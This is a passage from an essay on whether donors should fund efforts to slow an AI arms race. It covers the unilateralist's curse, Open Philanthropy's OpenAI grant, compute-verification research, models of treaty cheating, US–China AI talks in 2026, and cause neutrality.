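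In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik worried that warnings about an AI arms race might start one. A friend had pointed out that governments might take the idea seriously and begin racing sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the dangers of advanced AI with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent the technology, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Warning officers about the dangers of AI may therefore make them worry about falling behind.

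*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar case involving the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, left the Manhattan Project and helped found the Pugwash conferences.

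Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking about an AI race is not too risky. Films had already made super-powerful AI familiar, so staying silent would not stop the idea from spreading. Governments can't design inspections for a technology they haven't thought about. A government that considers the problem decades ahead also has time to negotiate before it loses much ground, while one that discovers it late may panic.

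The point about familiarity is stronger now than in 2013. Founders Pledge quotes Xi Jinping and the head of a Pentagon technology unit on the need to be ahead in AI, so a donor's pamphlet is unlikely to tell either government much that is new. The point about time has become weaker, because Tomasik assumed strong AI was decades away and a country would lose little by waiting.

How a campaign describes the race still matters. In an appeal for money to slow the race, Founders Pledge warns that AI may soon be "an utterly decisive military technology", and that the major powers may then have no choice but to launch national projects. A defence ministry could cite this warning to ask for a bigger budget. Material about accidents, which threaten every side, seems less likely to be used this way than material about who is winning.

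Founders Pledge accepts that unofficial dialogues could also speed up a race by showing each side what the other is doing. It thinks ignorance is usually more dangerous, though the models of racing support this only under some conditions. Participants may also lie, spy for their governments, or be arrested on false charges of spying. Organisers can reduce these risks by holding meetings in third countries and checking participants' claims against other sources.

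### Restraint on one side

A campaign that reaches only one government may persuade it to slow down while its rival carries on. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the usual cautionary example.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, months before signing a treaty banning such weapons. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

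Ken Alibek's memoir is the source for Founders Pledge's claim that the Soviets thought Nixon was bluffing. But in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*, Alibek writes that he and his colleagues had been gullible, and that the most senior officials must have known better. According to the review, the authorities saw the treaty as a chance to gain a monopoly, and told their scientists that it was a cover for continued American work.

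American agencies did give Moscow some reason for suspicion. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent passed on messages that the United States was secretly continuing. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

The evidence on the effect of these messages is mixed. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) summarises a long history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. By that account, Soviet officials appear to have at least increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were making one. Leitenberg told Congress two years later that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty, a conclusion he based on interviews with former officials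 and weapons scientists. Both claims could be true, since making more anthrax is a smaller decision than building a new programme.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) puts much more weight on Soviet politics. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten drugs but fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, had to win over officers who saw no need for biological weapons when the country had a growing nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas thinks the American exit may have strengthened these doubters, and that Smirnov probably answered them by claiming the Americans had moved their work to companies and universities. The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret,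 so some of this is informed guesswork.

If Zilinskas is right, both Soviet factions could use Nixon's decision as an argument. Had the American programme continued, Smirnov could have pointed to a real programme and also copied it, since Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 was visible in American work before 1969. The biologist Matthew Meselson, interviewed for PBS's *Plague War*, defends the renunciation on similar grounds. The United States already had nuclear weapons, he says, so it had no reason to pioneer another way of destroying whole countries for others to copy. He believes that many countries would otherwise have had vigorous programmes, which is plausible but impossible to check.

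The case is therefore weak evidence that restraint provokes a rival, but good evidence that a rival may ignore it. Britain's draft of the treaty provided for on-site inspection, but the two superpowers removed it. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence officer, told PBS that the greatest problem was going to sleep after signing a piece of paper. A donor who supports restraint in one country can reduce this danger by also paying for ways to check on its rival. But Nixon gave up a weapon his country could do without, while a government that thinks AI will decide the next war would give up much more by showing restraint.

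### Buying influence over a competitor

A donor may also try to make a race safer from inside one of the competitors. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the best-known attempt, a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

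OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money bought. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky could press for safety research and planning for future policy problems, and Open Philanthropy would learn which other grants were worth making.

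Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The disclosure was to its credit, but a donor deciding whether to back a competitor would ideally take advice from people with less at stake. (Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies have a similar difficulty.)

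Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant benefited OpenAI mainly by signaling approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so it gave a laboratory that was advancing AI the reputation of a safety project.

Other critics think that the money itself sped up AI progress. Even if OpenAI would have survived without the grant, they argue, it might have run fewer experiments or accepted worse terms from investors. Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have held its 2019 fundraising round and set up its for-profit company sooner, so the grant may even have slowed progress. OpenAI's first backers had also pledged up to $1 billion, and the $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of that. Karnofsky has since agreed that faster progress, other things being equal, leaves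 less time to prepare.

The benefits are even harder to see. According to one second-hand account, a member of the foundation's staff thought the board seat had led to good changes, but a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Because the case for the grant rested on influence, the public record can't show whether it did more good than harm. The money and the approval also helped OpenAI whether or not Karnofsky persuaded anyone. A gift like this makes the most sense when the competitor could easily get the same money elsewhere and the seat carries real power.

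### Looking partisan or foreign

A policy sometimes loses support because of who pays for it. If donors associated with one party fund the campaign for limits on AI, politicians in the other party may come to see limits as their opponents' cause. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the Senate votes for it, so losing one party's support would usually prevent ratification. Foreign funding also makes it easy for opponents to call a proposal a foreign attempt to hold the country back.

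Founders Pledge sees a gap of this kind in its own field. It finds that few unofficial dialogues represent right-of-centre American views, although it says most of the important arms control treaties passed under Republican administrations. The Nunn-Lugar law is a partial parallel. The plan that preceded it failed partly because it looked like foreign aid, which shows that a political label can hurt a policy. But the hostility was to the policy, not to the foundations whose research lay behind it, so the episode doesn't show how often donors give a cause the wrong label.

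A donor can respond by funding people whom both parties trust, and by letting each country's own organisations argue for limits there. Hiding the source of the money is probably unwise, because opponents who discover it will have a stronger argument against the work than if the donor had been open.

### When the most optimistic donor decides

All these risks are matters of judgement, so donors will disagree about them. Suppose five foundations separately consider a campaign that would do harm. Four see the danger and decline. The fifth underestimates it and pays, so the campaign goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning people decides for everyone because any one of them can act alone.

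In their model, a project has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm. Each donor's estimate is V plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each donor pays if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one donor wrongly pays for a harmful project, the chance that at least one of N donors does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table applies this to three harmful projects.

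| True value | 1 donor | 5 donors | 20 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |

The donors in the model are unselfish and their estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and it alone determines whether the project is funded. If a project instead needs every donor's agreement, the lowest estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to be too low. With five donors, a good project with a value of 1 would then fail 58 per cent of the time, because at least one of them would underestimate it enough to refuse.

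Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. One is for donors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may settle the disagreement. Another, for donors who can't talk, is for each to allow for the curse by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has turned it down. When projects are as likely to be good as bad and their values vary about as much as the errors in donors' estimates, each of two donors should give only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. By the same formula, four donors who follow this rule fund a project worth −1 about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and still fund a project worth 1 about 94 per cent of the time.

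The last remedy is for donors to defer to the group even if they still disagree with it. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If five donors vote on the project worth −1, a majority wrongly supports it only 3 per cent of the time.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse depends on donors acting naively on their own impressions. A rational donor knows that their decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction is evidence against acting. In the paper's example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75 per cent of the time, and an even chance of being right is enough for them to act. A rational person with a favourable impression then acts only about 15 per cent of the time. By the paper's formulas, this reduces the chance that somebody takes a harmful action from 99 per cent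 to 43 per cent. A majority vote reduces it to about 2 per cent, so talking to other donors is much more effective than reasoning cautiously alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, that acting alone has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. The Natural Resources Defense Council's seismometers in Kazakhstan are another example. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if other pressures already make people too timid, the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. Foundations that copy one another may well be too timid, so a donor shouldn't treat every refusal as evidence of danger. The donor would learn more by asking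 those who declined whether they feared harm or just had other priorities.

### How much risk of harm is too much?

Suppose a programme will either produce a benefit B or do harm. The probability of harm is q, and the harm is r times as large as the benefit. The expected value is

(1 − q)B − qrB,

which is positive only if q is below 1/(1 + r).

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, r is 1 and the programme is worth funding only if q is below 50 per cent. If the harm would be three times as large, q must be below 25 per cent. Someone who thinks the harm from speeding up OpenAI would have been three times the benefit of a good board member should therefore have supported the grant only if they were more than 75 per cent sure it would help.

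Most gifts to slow a race will probably neither prevent a disaster nor cause one, so q is the chance of harm given that the gift makes any difference. Suppose a gift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster and a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one. Its q is one third, so it passes the test if the two disasters are equally bad (r = 1) but fails if the one it might cause is three times as bad.

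The donor may not know r either. If r is equally likely to be 1 or 9, its average is 5, so q must be below 17 per cent. Averaging the thresholds for the two values, 50 and 10 per cent, would give 30 per cent, which is far too lenient because it doesn't account for how bad the worse case is.

Donors who want to act can also bias the test without meaning to, because they tend to choose a low q. Averaging several people's estimates works better. If r is 3 and a donor puts q at 20 per cent, the programme passes, but if four other well-informed people estimate 30, 35, 40 and 50 per cent, the average is 35 per cent and it fails. Passing the test shows only that the gift is better than nothing. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can estimate q and r for distant effects at all.

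### What can a donor take back?

The curse is worse when an action is irreversible, but Bostrom and colleagues note that even reversible mistakes take resources to undo and may do damage before anyone notices. The table ranks gifts from those that seem easiest to undo to those that seem hardest. The ranking is a judgement, and a particular grant might belong elsewhere.

| Gift | What the donor can stop | What may remain | Early sign of harm |
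|---|---|---|---|
| Research on inspection methods | Further work | Published details that help a cheat | Reviewers find a way to misuse the results |
| Unofficial dialogue | The next meeting | Information already exchanged | Officials cite the talks when asking for money to race |
| Public campaign | Advertising and staff | A partisan label, or greater fear of the rival | Support falls in one party as it rises in the other |
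| Money for a competitor | Later payments | Staff, technology and reputation | Safety work shrinks as a share of the whole |
| Campaign for one-sided restraint | Lobbying | A lead for the rival | The rival expands its facilities or refuses inspection |

Research is hard to undo once it has been published. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published an explanation. Four governments are thought to have known this until then, and each had chosen to keep it secret. A donor who pays for technical work on dangerous weapons can ask for an outside review before anyone publishes the results.

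Paying in instalments helps with most of the others, provided that the donor decides beforehand what would stop the next payment. Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant every year, and in more depth after three years. It would consider whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two organisations still agreed. These were sensible questions, but none directly addressed whether the grant was speeding up the race. If OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, the board seat would still matter, but the money might also have done harm.

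Some harm comes to light too late for any review to help. The ban on biological weapons took effect in March 1975, and the scientist who exposed the Soviet programme defected in October 1989. A three-year grant to promote the ban could have passed four reviews in that time. When a rival can hide its response for that long, the donor must judge the risk before giving, and should assume a higher q than the early reports suggest.

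## Should a donor fund research on coordination first?

A donor who fears that a campaign to slow an arms race might do harm could pay for research before deciding whether to go ahead. Not knowing a solution can then be a reason to give, because without the research the donor would have to guess. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a choice.

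### Paying to find out

Suppose a campaign has a 30 per cent chance of doing good worth 100 and a 70 per cent chance of doing harm worth 60. (All these numbers are invented.) Its expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60, or −12, so the donor shouldn't run it. Now suppose that research costing 5 would show for certain whether the campaign would do good or harm. The donor would run the campaign only if it would do good, so the whole plan is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5, or 25. The research adds value only by letting the donor call off a harmful campaign.

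Real research makes mistakes. If it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, the donor runs a good campaign with probability 0.24 and a harmful one with probability 0.14. The plan is then worth 24 − 8.4 − 5, or 10.6. For research with accuracy a, the plan is worth

72a − 47,

so the research isn't worth buying if its accuracy is below about 65 per cent. Below about 58 per cent it isn't even worth having for free, because the campaign would still be a bad bet after a favourable result.

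The donor's starting belief matters as well. The table shows the most that research could be worth before subtracting its cost.

| Chance that the campaign works | Campaign without research | Perfect research | Research that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −58.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | −44 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | −12 | 30 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| 90% | 84 | 6 | 0 |

Research is worth most to a donor who is unsure whether to fund the campaign, so confidence that nothing will work is a reason not to pay for it. A donor who thinks the campaign has a 1 per cent chance of success shouldn't pay 5 even for perfect research. At 10 per cent, a favourable result from fallible research raises the chance only to 31 per cent, which is still too low to justify funding the campaign.

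Some research improves a plan instead of testing it. If the donor spends 5 on a better inspection method that raises the campaign's chance of success from 30 to 45 per cent, the plan is worth 45 − 33 − 5, or 7. Much of the research on coordination is like this. It includes work on treaty design and models of races, but the most developed part is about how countries could check compliance with an agreement on AI.

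### What inspectors would check

Most proposals for limiting AI would work through computer chips, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), named after the kind of chip that most AI runs on, compares eight such proposals. It divides the task into watching known data centres, tracking newly made chips and finding undeclared ones.

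In a known data centre, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity use and network traffic. The owner would also declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors would need to rerun only a small part of the work to see whether they got the same result. If a cheat had falsified 1 per cent of the record, and inspectors reran 200 pieces chosen at random, they would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece.

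Engineers could also build controls into the chips, such as a licence that inspectors must renew or a limit on how fast chips exchange data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts the methods into six layers, which include methods inside the chips, methods around them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Several layers are useful partly because a government may distrust a chip its rival designed but trust its own sensor on the power cable.

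If doubts remain, inspectors can turn the power off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think existing ideas are technically good enough for known data centres, though they don't assess whether a government would admit foreign inspectors. More sophisticated methods matter mainly because they let permitted work continue, which makes an agreement easier to accept.

New chips are fairly easy to track for now, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. As a last resort, governments could stop production.

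### The chips nobody declared

The weak point is hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and satellites should do better. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

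Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, mostly by its cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres look much like ordinary buildings. Half a million H100s would fill 50 sites of that size, so a programme could stay hidden if 10,000 chips are enough to break the agreement. If better methods reduce the number to 1,000, a violator could use a far smaller building, and many more countries and companies could break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other two tasks do.

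*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists better algorithms among the core difficulties of verification. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across many sites, and it is hard to tell what a chip is doing when its owner wants to deceive you. None of these problems has been fully solved.

If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the number they may have to find. This is a good reason to start work on chip tracking early, even if no agreement is in sight.

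### How long could a pause last?

Checking compliance with an agreement may also get harder over time, even if everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. In the model, if the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. Most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less and less to copy while the leader is paused.

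But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed by then, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond as it had at the start of the pause.

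Gan then asks when cheating pays. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. A cheat whose rival does respond in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0),

or 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, it takes more monitoring to reach 32 per cent. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example this limit is reached when the follower can catch up in 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

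| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cannot begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | cannot begin |

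Research that halved the cost of monitoring would add about 13 months to the main example and allow an agreement to begin in the last case. So better inspection methods are most valuable when the rivals are nearly level, which is also when danger tends to be greatest in models of racing.

Gan warns that these months are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last, and some of the values behind them are not based on evidence. Deterrence at 32 per cent also means that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which a nervous government might not tolerate. The result changes in Gan's scenario where racing has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather be overtaken than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible, and cooperation can then hold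 from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The agreement eventually fails only because computing power keeps growing, so it would last longer if it also capped chip production. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a cap. Gan also assumes that the cost of monitoring stays fixed. If hidden sites become harder to find, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, the cost will rise and the agreement will fail sooner. Gan's model is partly meant to test a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years. On these figures, a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power.

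### What unofficial talks could add

Engineers in one country can design an inspection, but they can't tell whether the other country would accept it. Track 2 dialogue is partly a way to find out. Founders Pledge claims that it can also help experts agree on good ways to test AI systems, and that unofficial talks can grow into official ones or keep going when a new government drops the subject. It also claims that the talks can draw busy officials' attention to a neglected danger, and that they give the two sides another way to reach each other in a crisis.

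These claims are plausible, but Founders Pledge supports them mostly by reasoning. Its main historical example is Pugwash, which it says "led to" several arms control treaties, but the evidence for that is weaker than the wording suggests.

Its own grants are quite specific. Experts at the $100,000 Brookings dialogue also draft recommendations on military AI, and the €115,000 sessions in Thailand covered engineered pathogens. After a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which FAR AI supports, scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere signed a statement on the need for AI safety authorities. Although the signatories don't make policy, their statement shows that scientists on both sides can agree about the danger, which may matter in a race where each government has to believe the danger is real.

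Evidence that such talks influence governments is thin. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast about its dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, Brookings says that mutual interest rather than trust has sustained the talks, and that they have explored new issues before governments settled their positions. This is the organisers' own account. A better sign might be that the governments later reached understandings on a subject the dialogue had covered. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that the two countries have agreed to limit AI in the control of nuclear weapons, and that unofficial dialogues have multiplied. But keeping machines away from nuclear launch decisions is a fairly obvious idea, and officials could easily have reached it on their own.

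A donor could ask for evidence that is harder to explain away, such as a phrase that appeared in an unofficial paper before an official one, or an official's private account of which memo they used. Even that evidence wouldn't solve the problem the MacArthur evaluation found in nuclear talks, where officials valued the meetings but a few leaders they couldn't reach made the decisions.

### Where the official talks stand

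The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Preparatory work on what each side wanted to discuss might have prevented this mismatch, and a small grant can fund work like this.

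Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI after a two-year freeze (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Officials held the first session in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The plan was to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

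The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a broader remark by Xi that AI should remain under human control. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

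Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders will probably meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

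By late November 2026, the governments were talking regularly but had published no limit that an inspector could check. This is more promising for a donor than it sounds, because the most useful nuclear grants paid for work that a government was nearly ready to use, and somebody will soon have to decide what a guardrail is. But the talks may also achieve nothing. An understanding about human control is easy to announce, and it's hard to see how an inspector could tell from outside whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a machine's.

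### Would governments use the findings?

In the example at the start, the donor acted on the research, but verification research has to be acted on by a government. Suppose the research that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 15.6 if somebody uses it and nothing otherwise. It costs 5, so it is worth funding only if the chance that somebody uses it is above 32 per cent. At 10 per cent, the donor loses 3.4 on average.

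It isn't obvious who would use the research. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine parts of the American government with something to contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing AI models, let alone for talks with China about risk. Responsibility is divided in China too. If acting on a finding is nobody's job, the finding can go unused even if every official who reads it agrees.

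The talks may not last. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts have turned into airings of grievances or broken down over unrelated disputes, and that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a blockade. Research recommending that the United States ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments would also probably find few readers in Washington. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that a country that is behind needs something in return for holding back, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should reject any such deal, and Washington tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

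A donor can improve the odds by asking, before paying, which official wants the answer and what they would do with it. Both governments may also find it easier to trust work done by engineers from both countries. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, many of the tools for verifying treaties would also work for domestic regulation, so a method for checking what a data centre is doing could be useful even if the US and China never sign an agreement.

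Research avoids the problem if the donor can act on the results alone. For example, Evangelista left open whether Chinese scientists can reach their leaders as Velikhov reached Gorbachev. If a modest study could answer that question, a foundation could use it to decide whether to fund a much larger programme of meetings.

### Give now or later?

Research takes time, and the opportunity to slow a race may pass before it is finished. In the first example the donor loses nothing by waiting, because the campaign isn't worth running without research. But a campaign with a 50 per cent chance of working is worth 20 if run immediately, or 29 if run after the research that is right 80 per cent of the time. In that case, if there's more than about a 26 per cent chance that the opportunity will vanish during the research, the donor should skip the research and run the campaign.

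Deadlines also affect which research to fund. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a paper for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argued that donors should give extra weight to the possibility that AI comes soon. If it does, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so each piece of work will count for more. Future donors will also be too late to help, whereas they could still help if AI came later.

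He compares the value of work aimed at the two cases by multiplying three ratios:

(pₛ/pₗ) × (nₛ/nₗ) × (rₗ/rₛ).

Here s (soon) means within 20 years, and l (later) means in the 50 years after that. The chance of each case is p, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable even though early AI seemed much less likely.

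This assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. In a second model it does, and each field keeps growing in proportion to its size. The value of work on each case then depends on how likely the case is and how much work people have already done on it. Using the medians, the ratio of early-case to late-case value is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work for the late case is about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and drew only the weak conclusion that donors should look more at the early case.

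He was right to be cautious, because the first model gives 0.12 with his colleagues' lowest estimates and 153 with their highest. But the estimates of likelihood date from 2015. A donor who now thinks the early and late cases are equally likely, and accepts the other medians, gets 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both results favour preparing for the early case.

Waiting still has advantages. The donor can invest the money in the meantime, and a device designed around today's chips may be useless on the next generation. But waiting also risks missing the chance to use the research. If an opportunity to sign an agreement will come once, with equal probability in each of the next ten years, and an inspection method takes three years to develop, a donor who starts now will be ready for seven of those years, while one who waits two years will be ready for five. Waiting is then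 better only if it makes the money more than 40 per cent more effective. Investing at 5 per cent a year provides about 10 per cent, so most of the remaining gain has to come from knowing better what to build.

That could easily be true of specialised hardware. It is much less likely for chip tracking, where every year of delay leaves more chips to find, or for training inspectors.

### Is knowledge what is missing?

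Many people would say that governments already know how to slow a race but don't want to, and there is a lot of evidence for this view. A reactor's plutonium production can be estimated from its graphite, but no arms agreement has used this method. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes anything to "control or stifle" superintelligence. Even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is mostly about tools, lists political will as a priority for future work.

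The usual reply is that tools must exist before a political opening, because leaders can change their minds faster than engineers can build them. Trump publicly rejected guardrails in September and announced them in November. In 1986 seismologists reached Kazakhstan within weeks of an agreement because suitable instruments already existed. Inspecting AI may require data centres that both countries trust, or chips that can run AI systems but not train them, and nobody could produce these in a few weeks.

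Better verification tools may also make leaders more willing. One president may reject a pause only because cheats could get away with it. Another may refuse because inspectors would see too much. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to check an agreement can itself threaten a country's security. Inspections that reveal less would help with this. But some governments ask for better verification as a polite way to say no, and they will find another objection once that one is met.

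An agreement needs both willing governments and working tools, so its chance is roughly the chance that governments are willing multiplied by the chance that the tools are ready. Suppose research raises the chance that the tools are ready from 20 to 50 per cent. This adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an agreement if the chance that governments will be willing is 50 per cent, but only 1.5 points if it is 5 per cent. The objection can therefore make research ten times less valuable, but the research would still have some value.

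The same calculation applies to campaigns. Raising the chance of political will from 5 to 10 per cent increases the chance of having both the will and the tools by 1 percentage point if the tools have a 20 per cent chance of being ready, and by 2.5 points if they have a 50 per cent chance. Doing research first therefore makes a later campaign more valuable, up to a point. Once an inspection method has passed a realistic test, another study of it will probably achieve less than paying somebody to persuade a government to try it.

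## Should a cause-neutral donor choose this over proven charities?

Work on coordination could be worth funding and still be the wrong choice, because the same money might do more good if spent on mosquito nets. A donor who already cares about arms races may not mind this, but a cause-neutral donor has to compare the two.

### What neutrality asks of a donor

Cause neutrality means choosing which problem to fund solely by expected good. The EA Forum's *Cause neutrality* gives the example of someone who values everyone's welfare equally and has a relative with dementia. That person should fund dementia research only if it is the most effective way to help people. Means neutrality applies the same rule to methods, so a donor would pay for a dialogue, a lawsuit or a laboratory, whichever would do the most good.

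In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill derives both from the assumptions that the donor wants to do as much good as possible with a given sum and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. He excludes methods that violate moral constraints. A donor who is neutral in this sense can still be sure which cause is best and give their whole donation to it.

For a donor who funds work on arms races, cause neutrality mostly means being willing to stop. A retired diplomat who spent thirty years on arms control should give to malaria charities instead if they do more good, and a malaria doctor should be willing to fund arms control if that does more good.

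Cause neutrality is different from impartiality between people of different countries, which means treating a Chinese, Russian or American death as equally bad. MacAskill's definition includes both, but someone could care only about their own country and still compare causes without favouritism. Impartiality between people affects which projects look good. Suppose a policy lowers the risk of a disaster in the United States by one percentage point and raises the risk of an equally deadly one in China by two. A patriotic American donor might approve, but an impartial one would not.

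Neither cause neutrality nor impartiality between people requires political neutrality, which means refusing to take sides between the rivals. A donor who counts every life equally might decide to help one government because they conclude that its rival would use a decisive technology much more brutally. They should want strong evidence first, since people on both sides tend to believe this about the other. Political neutrality is still useful to people who organise unofficial talks, because experts from both countries have to trust them.

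### Can a neutral donor insist on measured results?

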